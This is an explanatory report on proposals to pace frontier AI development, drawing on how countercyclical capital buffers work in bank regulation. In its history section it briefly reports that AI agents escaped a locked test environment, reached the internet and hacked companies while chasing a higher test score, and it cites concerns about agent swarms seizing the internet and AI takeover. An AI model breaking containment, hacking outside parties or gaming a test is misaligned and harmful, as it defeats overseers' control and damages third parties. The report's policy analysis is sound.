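# Adjustable limits on the pace of frontier AI development, modelled on countercyclical bank regulation

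## What is a throttle on AI development, and why look to bank regulation?

A throttle on AI development is a limit on how fast companies may improve their most capable AI models, which an authority can tighten or loosen by a known procedure. No government operates one yet. Interest grew in 2026, when executives and researchers at the leading AI companies began to call for "pacing" the frontier, meaning deliberately governing how fast AI advances without halting it. Few of them have explained how anyone would set the permitted pace, measure it or change it. Bank regulators have worked on a similar problem since the financial crisis of 2008. Their answer, the countercyclical capital buffer, dates from 2010. It is a capital requirement that authorities raise in a boom and lower when trouble comes.

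Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including models that their developers use only in-house. Each model is a huge set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well and succeeds at tasks. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips in data centres, and the capacity to do it is called compute. Companies also use compute for inference (running finished models for customers), safety work, and experiments on how to make models more capable. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees compute as a source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain frontier AI, because the technology needs a great deal of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain.

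Capability, meaning what a model can do, is harder to measure. One common metric is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites data in which the time horizon doubles roughly every seven months.

AI systems now do some of the work of building AI. In automated AI research, they write the code, run the experiments and, at a later stage, decide which experiments are worth running. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Better models could speed up the research that produces still better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. This possibility is the main reason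 the debate about AI has turned to the pace of development.

### Pauses, thresholds and throttles

A pause sets the pace of development to zero for a while. The best-known proposal is the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter received over 33,000 signatures, according to Longterm Wiki, but AI companies did not pause.

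A threshold set in advance doesn't affect the pace of development until a model crosses it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop if they find any. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, though experts could agree on this and still disagree about how dangerous is sufficient.

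A throttle limits the speed of AI development before developers get close to any line they must not cross. Suppose a regulator lets each company increase the compute it uses for capabilities research by 50% a year (the numbers here are invented). Published measurements then show models improving much faster than safety testers can examine them, so the regulator cuts the limit to 20%. When the testers catch up, the regulator raises it back to 50%. Compute is the limited quantity here, meaning the quantity the regulator restricts directly, and the published measurements are the indicators.

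These tools can be combined. A pause is a throttle set to zero, and crossing a threshold could trigger a new throttle setting. But each tool requires something quite different of the authority. To enforce a pause, someone has to be able to tell that training has stopped. A threshold requires a good test and the willingness to act on it once. Running a throttle requires measuring continuously and making unpopular decisions repeatedly, including in years when nothing has gone wrong.

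### What regulators changed after 2008

Bank regulation is relevant to that last demand. A bank funds most of its lending with borrowed money and a small share with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. A bank with capital equal to 5% of its loans becomes insolvent once it loses more than that 5%. Before 2008, regulators set capital requirements mainly by examining each bank on its own. They missed that many banks held similar mortgage investments and relied on the same short-term lenders. When each bank tried to save itself by selling assets and cutting loans, prices fell and credit became scarce, which hurt all the others. Regulators also missed that measured risk is lowest near the top of a boom, when few borrowers default and house prices are still rising, so banks could meet the requirements most easily just as the danger was building.

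Macroprudential regulation addresses these risks to the whole financial system, rather than the soundness of one bank. One of its tools is the countercyclical capital buffer, adopted in 2010 by the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from the main economies agree on common standards. National authorities raise the buffer requirement when credit grows unusually fast, guided by a formula they may overrule, and release it in bad times so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

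AI developers are in a similar position. Each gains by moving fast, the risk falls on everyone, and any developer that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Bank regulation also has a sixteen-year record of officials coping with late data, misleading indicators and pressure to be lenient in good times, while AI policy has no such record. The comparison is imperfect, however, because regulators designed the buffer primarily to make banks more resilient, with slowing the boom as a possible extra benefit, whereas an AI throttle would have to control the pace of development.

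### How the idea of a limited pace developed

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders twice suggested limiting the rate of AI progress. In February, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. In May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers could agree to hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. Compute is much easier to measure than capability, but capability is what people worry about. Neither proposal included a numerical limit, a method of measurement or a way to revise the limit.

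The comparison with finance appeared the same summer, when Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Foreign Affairs* for "technoprudentialism". Their proposal drew more on finance's institutions than on its regulatory tools. They wanted international bodies to identify and contain AI's threats to global stability without stifling innovation, as the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund do for finance.

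Axios traces the events of 2026 that moved the idea from essays into politics. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

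A week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

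The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and IFP later put the number at over 1,300. A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. One tally, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the signatories at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% at Anthropic alone, so the letter is poor evidence of what the typical employee thinks. Its weight comes from its senior signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it officially.

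Mowshowitz thinks support was broad because the request was modest, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether the time to act has come. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, signed even though he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, saying that having no plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long believed that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, considers this vagueness a fault. He argues that readers can take "emerging risks" to mean this summer's hacking incidents, while some signatories had human extinction in mind.

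In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slowing down now. Amodei had earlier dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. Two things changed his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because nobody could have used the time, as the models of that period were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment, or making models pursue what their developers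 intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he named five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### The case for pacing, in several versions

Amodei supports pacing AI development but rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he thinks careful developers can build it safely.

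The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario forecasts, proposes starting with a temporary halt because it is simple. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group wrote within days of the July letter, says the US government could order a halt with essentially no preparation, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The halt would be a stopgap until adjustable limits were ready, and the group would consider skipping it if catastrophic capabilities still looked far off. The group sees the matter as urgent because it thinks the risk is high. In a worked example, meant only as an illustration, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and good regulation lowers this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Anyone who believes figures remotely like these will not wait for a well-calibrated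 instrument, though the whole exercise will seem bizarre to someone who puts the risk below 1%.

IFP's researchers commit to much less. They find real evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much weaker evidence for any particular view of how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They therefore propose preparing now and acting only if a condition is met. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies began doing that research, incentives would shift their compute and talent towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. This is closer to a threshold than to a throttle, and IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster under it than it does today.

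Some people whose main worry is bad regulation also support pacing. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in April in *Failing the Future* that every month the industry spends staving off political action makes the eventual policies worse. By November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expected some attempt at pacing in the near future whatever the industry wanted. He still thought a pause would be a blunder, since development would resume later from a worse position. Pacing could "flatten the curve", he argued, but only if somebody works out a mechanism before frightened policymakers adopt a flawed one. IFP shares the concern and points to the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument doesn't depend on believing in catastrophe,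 but it assumes that a moderate limit would satisfy the public rather than make it want a stricter one.

### The case against slowing

Advocates of pacing are among those who expect delay to do the most harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year's delay will mean deaths that could have been prevented. IFP replies that compute withdrawn from internal research could go to customers and spread existing benefits faster. That is a fair answer for anything today's models can do, but not for a cure that needs a better model. The financial stakes are also large. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI.

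The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, doubts that Chinese developers would hold back just because American ones did, and the Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would hamper the United States. The AI Futures Project answers that a domestic limit would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's answer, which is that the US has other means of restraining China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Both replies depend on the size of the American lead, so they support a modest slowdown while the US is well ahead and get weaker as the lead shrinks.

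Other opponents doubt that there is a reason to slow down. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Amodei claimed a drastic acceleration a month later. In theory, an adjustable limit has an advantage over a pause here, because a throttle that follows measured progress would not tighten if the acceleration never came.

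Some critics distrust the companies calling for regulation. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of them, "They could just stop," and Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to regulate and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This distrust is a good reason to care who would control a throttle, but it has little bearing on whether there should be one.

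Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and signed the July letter, gives the most general account of the benefits and drawbacks of restraint. He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, even if AIs do most of the safety work. He says that an opponent who admits that slowing down might be the only way for humanity to survive, but still refuses to prepare for it, has a plan "to die". He concludes that there is quite a strong case for "building the brakes", so that slowing down is possible if stronger evidence arrives.

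He is much less sure about using them. Algorithmic progress is harder to police than chips, and it makes any compute that escapes the limit more potent. International restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or let authoritarian governments gain ground. Poorly executed restraint could provoke a backlash without improving safety. It could also build up an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that hits an unprepared society when the limit is lifted. Loosening a throttle in steps would release that stock gradually, but holding it tight for years would build up an overhang just as a pause does.

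Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). He expects green-lighting to be considerably harder to organise between countries, because judging whether a rival's next model is safe may require seeing its algorithms. Every decision to loosen a throttle is a green light, so a throttle cannot postpone this problem the way a pure pause can.

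## How does the countercyclical capital buffer work?

Regulators set the countercyclical capital buffer as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a weight reflecting its estimated risk. If mortgages have a weight of 35% and company loans a weight of 100%, a bank with 100 million of each has risk-weighted assets of 135 million.

The buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5%. It is added to two permanent requirements, a minimum of 4.5% and a "conservation" buffer of 2.5%, so at full size it raises an ordinary bank's required common equity (shareholders' money and retained profits) by more than a third. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out a formula that gives a suggested rate each quarter, known as the buffer guide. National officials then choose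 the actual rate.

### From credit data to a buffer rate

The calculation starts with the ratio of private credit to GDP. Private credit means everything that households and non-financial companies owe, whether to a bank, a bond investor or a lender abroad. The Committee chose this broad measure because a debt boom can hurt banks even if other lenders financed it, and because the total stays the same when borrowers move from banks to other lenders. It left out government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones.

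A high ratio is not a warning in itself, since private debt tends to grow relative to GDP as a country's financial system develops. The Committee therefore compares the ratio with its own long-run trend, using the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics. The filter picks the trend line that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ [y(t) − τ(t)]² + λ Σ {[τ(t+1) − τ(t)] − [τ(t) − τ(t−1)]}²

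Here y(t) is the credit-to-GDP ratio in quarter t, and τ(t) is the trend. The sum on the left grows when the trend moves away from the data. The sum on the right grows when the trend's slope changes from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets how much weight those changes in slope get. If λ were zero, the trend would match the data exactly, and as λ increases, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists usually set it at 1,600 to study business cycles in quarterly data. The Committee set it at 400,000, which suits cycles about four times as long, because credit booms build up over many years.

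The filter is also "one-sided", meaning that officials rerun the calculation every quarter with the data up to that quarter and keep only the last point of the trend line. The trend for 2006 therefore uses no data from 2007, just as a regulator in 2006 would have had none.

The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. It translates into a buffer as follows:

- With a gap of 2 points or less, the buffer is zero.
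- Between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.
- With a gap of 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5%.

Suppose private credit is 150% of GDP and its trend is 144%. The gap is 6 points, halfway between 2 and 10, so the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with 400 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold an extra 5 billion of capital. Each further point on the gap adds 1.25 billion to that requirement, up to a maximum of 10 billion when the gap reaches 10 points.

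The Committee's figures for the United Kingdom show what buffer the formula would have implied before the financial crisis. The gap was below zero until the end of 2003. It passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, reaching 2.8, which implied a buffer of 0.25%. In the two quarters after the end of 2005, the gap rose from 4.9 to 9.7 and the implied buffer from about 0.9% to 2.4%. The British crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, so the formula would have given three years' warning, but most of the increase in the buffer would have come late. Since banks get up to a year to comply with an increase, many would have been finishing their preparations just as the crisis started.

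### Why the Committee chose the credit gap

The choice rests on *Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and colleagues, 2010), which compared three groups of possible indicators: economic aggregates such as GDP growth, credit growth and asset prices; bank profits and losses; and credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.

Most of the candidate indicators had an obvious defect. GDP goes up and down much more often than banking crises occur. Property and share prices climb before a crisis, but they start falling towards trend well before the banks get into trouble, so a buffer tied to them would shrink too early. Bank profits worked very well for Britain and the United States before 2008 and for Spain in the early 1990s, but poorly almost everywhere else. Bank losses are low in every good year, however strong the boom, so a rule based on them would require a large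 buffer early in any expansion. Credit spreads did well before 2008, but in the US using them would have meant a bigger build-up before the mild recession of 2001. The credit gap performed best because it tended to rise smoothly and far above zero before the worst crises.

The Committee published the gap for 24 past crises. For the nine it classed as very severe, the gap in the year before the crisis averaged 17 points and was above 10 in eight cases. The exception was Japan in 1992, where the gap was around 12 three and four years before the crisis but had fallen to 2.5 in the final year. A regulator who followed the formula mechanically would have released almost the whole buffer before the crisis.

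The record is weaker for other crises. The gap averaged 10 points before nine less severe crises with domestic causes, but it was under 2 before the crises in France in 1994 and South Africa in 1989. It averaged only 2.7 before six crises that reached a country mainly from abroad. Germany's gap was minus 11 in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007. The gap measures what Germans owe, which is a poor guide to the foreign assets that German banks have bought.

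The thresholds of 2 and 10 come from the same history. The Committee wanted the lower one to trip two or three years before a crisis, so that banks had time to raise capital, but to stay untripped in normal times. It wanted the upper one low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before the major crises. This is a sensible way to choose thresholds, but it means the Committee judged the formula on the same crises it had used to tune it. The formula's good fit to 24 past crises is therefore weaker evidence than a good forecast of the next few would be.

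### Raising the buffer and letting it go

Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, while a cut applies immediately. The notice period lets a profitable bank meet the higher requirement fairly easily by keeping more of its earnings. A bank in a crisis needs relief at once, because a delay would push it to cut lending. The notice period also uses up part of any warning the indicator gives, so the Committee advises authorities to review the data at least quarterly.

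Each bank's buffer rate is a weighted average of the rates in all the countries where it has private-sector credit exposures, according to the Bank for International Settlements' page *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*. A bank with three quarters of its lending in a country with a 2% buffer and the rest in a country with none has a requirement of 1.5%. This depends on reciprocity, an agreement that each country's authorities will apply other countries' rates to their own banks' lending there.

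A bank that falls short of the buffer must limit what it pays out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, but it keeps its licence and can go on lending. The limits tighten as the shortfall grows (Coelho and Restoy, 2024, *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus*). For this purpose, the Basel III rules combine the countercyclical and conservation buffers into a single range and divide it into four equal bands. A bank must retain at least 40% of its earnings in the top band, 60% in the second, 80% in the third and 100% in the lowest, which sits just above the minimum capital requirement.

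The bank in the earlier example, with 400 billion of risk-weighted assets, needs 33 billion of capital: 18 billion for the minimum, 10 billion for the conservation buffer and 5 billion for the countercyclical buffer. If it has exactly that and loses 3 billion on bad loans, it falls into the top band and may pay out no more than 60% of its earnings. If the authority then cuts the countercyclical buffer to zero, the requirement drops to 28 billion. The bank now has 2 billion more than it needs, so it no longer faces payout limits and has enough capital for about 29 billion of new risk-weighted lending.

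Releasing the buffer matters even though banks may dip into it without a release. Schroth (2025), in *Anticipating changes in bank buffer capital requirements*, a Bank of Canada staff note, explains that banks care more about steady payments to their shareholders than about a steady supply of loans. A bank that has lost money is therefore more likely to shrink its lending than to enter the zone where those payments are limited. The limits encourage banks to hold the capital but also discourage them from using it, and a release solves this by removing the limits.

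The credit gap does not help regulators decide when to release the buffer. The British gap kept rising through the crisis, to 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was shrinking. A rule tied mechanically to the gap would have kept the buffer at its maximum when it needed to be released. GDP was a poor guide too, since in several countries, including Britain and the US, it kept growing for over a year after the crisis began.

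Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, found that credit spreads are better for deciding when to release the buffer, because they react as soon as banks come under strain. But the Basel Committee did not trust any one measure enough to prescribe it. Some market measures captured the start of the 2008 crisis perfectly, but their data covered no other crisis. One measure with a longer record, the gap between interbank and government borrowing rates, fell during the British and American banking crises of the 1980s and 1990s.

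The Committee therefore left the release to officials' judgement. If a boom ends without a crisis, they can lower the buffer in steps. In a crisis they should cut it promptly and say how long they expect the cut to last, because a bank that fears the buffer will soon go back up will hold on to the capital. Banks are free to use the released capital, and may pay it out to shareholders unless their supervisor stops them.

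### Guided discretion

Officials don't have to follow the formula when they raise the buffer either. They must calculate the guide, publish it regularly and explain their decisions, but the Committee says the guide "does not need to play a dominant role". *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Miettinen and Nier (2025), calls this kind of arrangement "guided discretion", meaning that officials use indicators to inform a decision but aren't bound by them.

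There are good reasons to give regulators discretion. The ratio of credit to GDP can rise because GDP has fallen, and a higher requirement would then make a recession worse. The trend is purely statistical and is unreliable around turning points. Drehmann, Borio and colleagues compared indicators and found one they thought worked well, but they still concluded that a fully rule-based buffer might not be possible.

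In practice, officials rely heavily on their discretion. Banka Slovenije's *Countercyclical capital buffer 1st quarter of 2026* lists indicators of credit, interest rates, funding, incomes and property prices, but describes expert judgement as key to the final decision. According to RegAlert's *CSSF Regulation No 25-06 of 30 December 2025* (2025), Luxembourg cited economic and geopolitical uncertainty when it kept its buffer at 0.5% in early 2026, although its credit gap was negative.

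Publishing the guide makes such departures visible, so banks, politicians and foreign regulators can ask about them. But this is a fairly weak constraint, because there are so many indicators that an authority can usually find one that supports what it already wanted to do, and the guidance doesn't require it to act when the gap is high.

### The positive neutral rate

The buffer's default rate was originally zero. Authorities were to raise it only when credit was growing too fast, which the Committee expected to happen infrequently. In practice it happened too rarely. After 2008 the credit gap in many countries was negative for years, because the boom before the crisis had pulled the trend up. Miettinen and Nier count about 85 jurisdictions that had introduced a framework for the buffer since 2016. When the pandemic began in 2020, only 17 had a positive rate to cut.

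The pandemic also showed that shocks to banks can have causes other than a credit boom. Miettinen and Nier looked at past crises in 67 countries and found a correlation of just 0.3 between credit growth before a crisis and the share of loans that went bad in it. In emerging markets the correlation was close to zero. So although fast credit growth is a reason for banks to hold more capital, they may still need a buffer when credit is growing slowly.

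Authorities have responded with a positive neutral rate, a buffer level above zero that applies in ordinary times, before any indicator signals a boom. The Bank of England adopted one early and now aims for about 2%. According to Coelho and Restoy, its Financial Policy Committee first uses a set of indicators to judge where the country is in the financial cycle, then uses stress tests, which simulate a severe downturn, to judge whether banks could absorb a shock. The buffer stays at the neutral rate when vulnerabilities are near their long-run average and the banks look resilient.

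The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) reports that the committee kept the rate at 2% so that banks could absorb unexpected shocks without restricting lending. Household and company debt was low by historical standards, which under the original approach would have been an argument for a rate of zero.

In 2022 the Basel Committee said that it supported positive neutral rates on a voluntary basis. Its *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) found that at least 17 jurisdictions had such a framework or were introducing one. Some had to change the law first. Until 2023, for example, Hong Kong law allowed a buffer above zero only when credit growth was excessive.

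There is no agreed formula for the neutral rate. Most authorities start from stress tests or the losses in earlier crises, then apply judgement. The Dutch central bank started from the 12 billion euros that Dutch banks had lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016, and arrived at 2%. It also wanted the buffer to be large enough for a partial release to be useful. The Bank of England has estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit. If that is right, even the Basel formula's maximum of 2.5% would have been well below what they needed.

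In some countries, authorities add the neutral rate to the buffer they would require in a boom anyway, so the peak requirement is higher. In others, they start building the buffer earlier but stop at the same level. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a joint report on neutral rates in January 2025. According to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*, the European authorities that use the approach do not expect it to raise requirements at the peak of the cycle.

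Miettinen and Nier describe the resulting cycle, in which the authority gradually raises the buffer to the neutral rate in normal times, and goes higher if risks build up. In a crisis it cuts the buffer, to zero if need be, and leaves it low until banks are profitable enough to rebuild it. Outside a crisis, it does not cut the buffer below the neutral rate, even if the credit gap falls. For countries with poor data, they suggest an even simpler version with two settings, a fixed positive rate in normal times and zero in a crisis. They argue that it is usually easier to recognise a crisis that has begun than to spot a boom that is getting dangerous.

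They also see a political advantage in a neutral rate. Under the original design, officials who wanted to raise the buffer had to prove that credit was excessive, against opposition from banks and politicians who were enjoying the boom. With a neutral rate, banks hold a buffer without anyone having to prove that. Officials still use the credit gap, but mainly to decide whether to go above the neutral rate.

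The table lists the neutral rates that Miettinen and Nier recorded in January 2025, with later changes taken from national authorities and the ESRB's *Annual Report 2025*. Some countries were still phasing theirs in.

| Neutral rate | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Cyprus (as a minimum), Greece (from October 2026), United Arab Emirates |
| 0.75% | Portugal |
| 1% | Australia, Chile, Czech Republic, Estonia, Georgia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa, Spain (from October 2026) |
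| 1.5% | Armenia, Ireland, New Zealand |
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland (from September 2026), Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 2–2.5% | Iceland |

The actual rate can be higher than the neutral one. Cyprus has decided on 1.5%, citing rising risks, and the Czech Republic will raise its rate to 1.5% in July 2027 because of strong lending and rising house prices, as Jyotsna V reports in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*. Norway has no official neutral rate but says its buffer should normally be in the upper part of the 0–2.5% range.

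By the end of March 2026, 25 countries in the European Economic Area had a positive buffer in force or announced, and 17 of them used a positive neutral approach. The Philippines introduced one in May 2026, while the United States has never raised its buffer above zero. The Bank of England has begun working with other regulators to replace the various capital buffers with a single one that authorities can release in a crisis.

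## Have banking tools slowed booms?

The countercyclical buffer is mainly a reserve against losses. The cost of holding it may also make banks lend less in a boom, which is usually treated as a bonus, although Swiss law gives the two aims equal weight, according to *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (Basten and Koch, 2015). An AI throttle would need to slow booms, and the evidence that banking tools do this is poor, though there is much better evidence that reserves help in a downturn.

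### Spain's reserves in boom and bust

The longest test began in Spain in 2000, a decade before the Basel buffer existed. Banks set aside part of their profits, called provisions, to cover bad loans. They usually do this once borrowers are in trouble, so they set aside very little in a boom. Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, added "dynamic" provisions, based on the difference between a bank's current provisions for bad loans and their average over the last lending cycle. A bank paid this difference into a fund in good years, when its current provisions were below average, and drew the money out in bad years. A formula set the amounts, so no official had to decide that a boom was under way.

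Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) studied the effects in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, using Spain's credit register, which records almost every business loan in the country. The formula affected some banks more than others because they held different kinds of loans. Many firms borrowed from several banks, so the researchers could compare how much those banks lent to the same firm in the same months. If the more affected bank cut its lending more, the firm's own prospects could not explain the difference.

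During the boom, the harder-hit banks did cut lending. An early version of the study, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), found that an extra provision worth 0.1% of a bank's assets reduced the credit it offered a given firm by about 4 percentage points. But firms turned to other lenders, so their total borrowing fell by only about 1 percentage point after two quarters, with no measurable effect after three. The firms' assets, employment and chances of survival didn't change.

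Estrada and Saurina report in *Spanish Boom-Bust and Macroprudential Policy* that Spain's private debt still rose from 103% of GDP at the start of 1999 to 206% at the end of 2007. Bank lending to builders and property developers rose from 10% of GDP to 42%. This happened even though the provisions were substantial. They took 15% to 20% of banks' net operating income each quarter, and at its peak the fund equalled 1.5% of risk-weighted loans, or 60% of the largest buffer the Basel formula can give.

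Estrada and Saurina, who both worked at the Banco de España, blame the size of the boom. Spain had joined the euro, and the European Central Bank's interest rate was on average 3.8 percentage points below the level a standard rule of thumb for monetary policy suggested for Spain. Capital flowed in from abroad at about 20% of GDP a year. In 2005, new international accounting standards also led Spain to lower the ceiling on the fund, which loosened the requirement for most banks in the middle of the boom.

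A requirement that affected banks more evenly might have worked better, because firms were able to switch to banks that were much less affected. But the 2017 version of the study also found that lenders outside the rules took some of the business, and a more even requirement for banks would not have stopped that.

The provisions had barely affected firms in the boom, but they mattered a great deal in the bust, when credit was scarce. For each extra percentage point of reserves at its banks, a firm received 9 points more credit, its employment was 6 points higher, and it was 1 point more likely to survive. Switching banks no longer worked, because the share of applications from new customers that banks granted fell by almost 30%.

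Even so, the fund was too small. The Banco de España had calibrated it on the 1993 recession, when GDP fell by a little over 1%, but GDP fell by 3.6% in 2009 and by another 3.3% over 2012 and 2013. The share of private-sector loans in default or seriously overdue rose from 0.6% in 2006 to 14% in 2013, and the banks eventually used up the fund.

### Switzerland's mortgage buffer

In February 2013 Switzerland became the first country to activate the Basel buffer. The government applied it only to home loans, at 1% of their risk-weighted value, and gave banks until September to comply. In January 2014 it raised the rate to 2%.

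Basten and Koch calculate the cost of the first step. A typical mortgage of 1 million francs had a risk weight of 40%, so it counted as 400,000 francs of risk-weighted assets and required 4,000 francs of extra capital. If shareholders' money costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, a generous assumption, the bank pays an extra 400 francs a year, or 0.04% of the loan. A charge of that size will deter few people who expect house prices to rise.

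The researchers had unusually good data on how banks behaved. Each household that requested a mortgage on a Swiss comparison website received binding offers from several banks, all of which saw the same anonymised facts. In the final version of the study, Basten (2020) found no sign that banks refused to lend because of the buffer. Banks that specialised in mortgages or had little spare capital raised their rates by 0.08 percentage points more than other banks did. This slowed their mortgage growth, but competitors lent more instead, and growth across the market did not slow significantly.

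Mortgages moved to banks better able to bear losses, which has some value. But Basten and Koch found that the buffer did not discourage the weaker banks from lending to households with small deposits, who are riskier borrowers.

The buffer also affected lending outside the mortgage market. Auer, Matyunina and Ongena (2022), in *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending*, found that the banks most exposed to the buffer lent more to businesses, particularly small and risky ones, and charged them more for it. Because the requirement applied only to mortgages, it had made other kinds of loans relatively attractive.

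### The release of March 2020

The pandemic tested the other half of the design, cutting the buffer in a downturn. Of the 17 countries with a buffer to cut, most cut it to zero and six kept part of it. The Bank of England lowered its buffer rate from 1% to zero and said the cut could support £190 billion of lending. The European Central Bank relaxed several capital requirements at once, freeing €120 billion that banks could use to absorb losses or to finance up to €1.8 trillion of loans, according to *Buffer stops: why EU banks haven’t used Covid capital relief*, published by the trade publication Risk.net.

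These figures show what banks could have lent, but banks did not lend on that scale. Abad and Garcia Pascual (2023), in *Usability of Bank Capital Buffers*, found no evidence that banks ran down their buffers to any meaningful extent, whether by falling below the regulatory threshold or only below their own internal targets. At first sight, the buffers seem to have been useless in the one crisis that tested them.

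Studies of individual banks are more encouraging. *Useful, usable, and used?*, by Mathur, Naylor and Rajan, looked at UK mortgages, which were a good test because the government's pandemic loan guarantees did not cover them. It compared lenders that received more relief from the buffer cut with those that received less, before and after the cut. Banks with little capital to spare tightened their standards, while those that gained most from the cut were more likely to keep lending to riskier borrowers. The revised version, *Creditable capital* (2023), concludes that cutting the buffer works better than policies that address only one of the reasons banks hold back. A bank may fear its supervisor, the payout limits or the reaction of investors, and a lower requirement eases all three fears.

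Miettinen and Nier review similar findings from Hong Kong and the European Union, where the effect was again strongest at banks that had been close to their requirements. Victoria Saporta of the Bank of England argues in *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers* that cutting requirements supported lending even at banks that were not close to them. The Basel Committee's own evaluation (2022) more cautiously reports "some indications" that banks with more spare capital lent more, and further evidence that temporary cuts in requirements helped.

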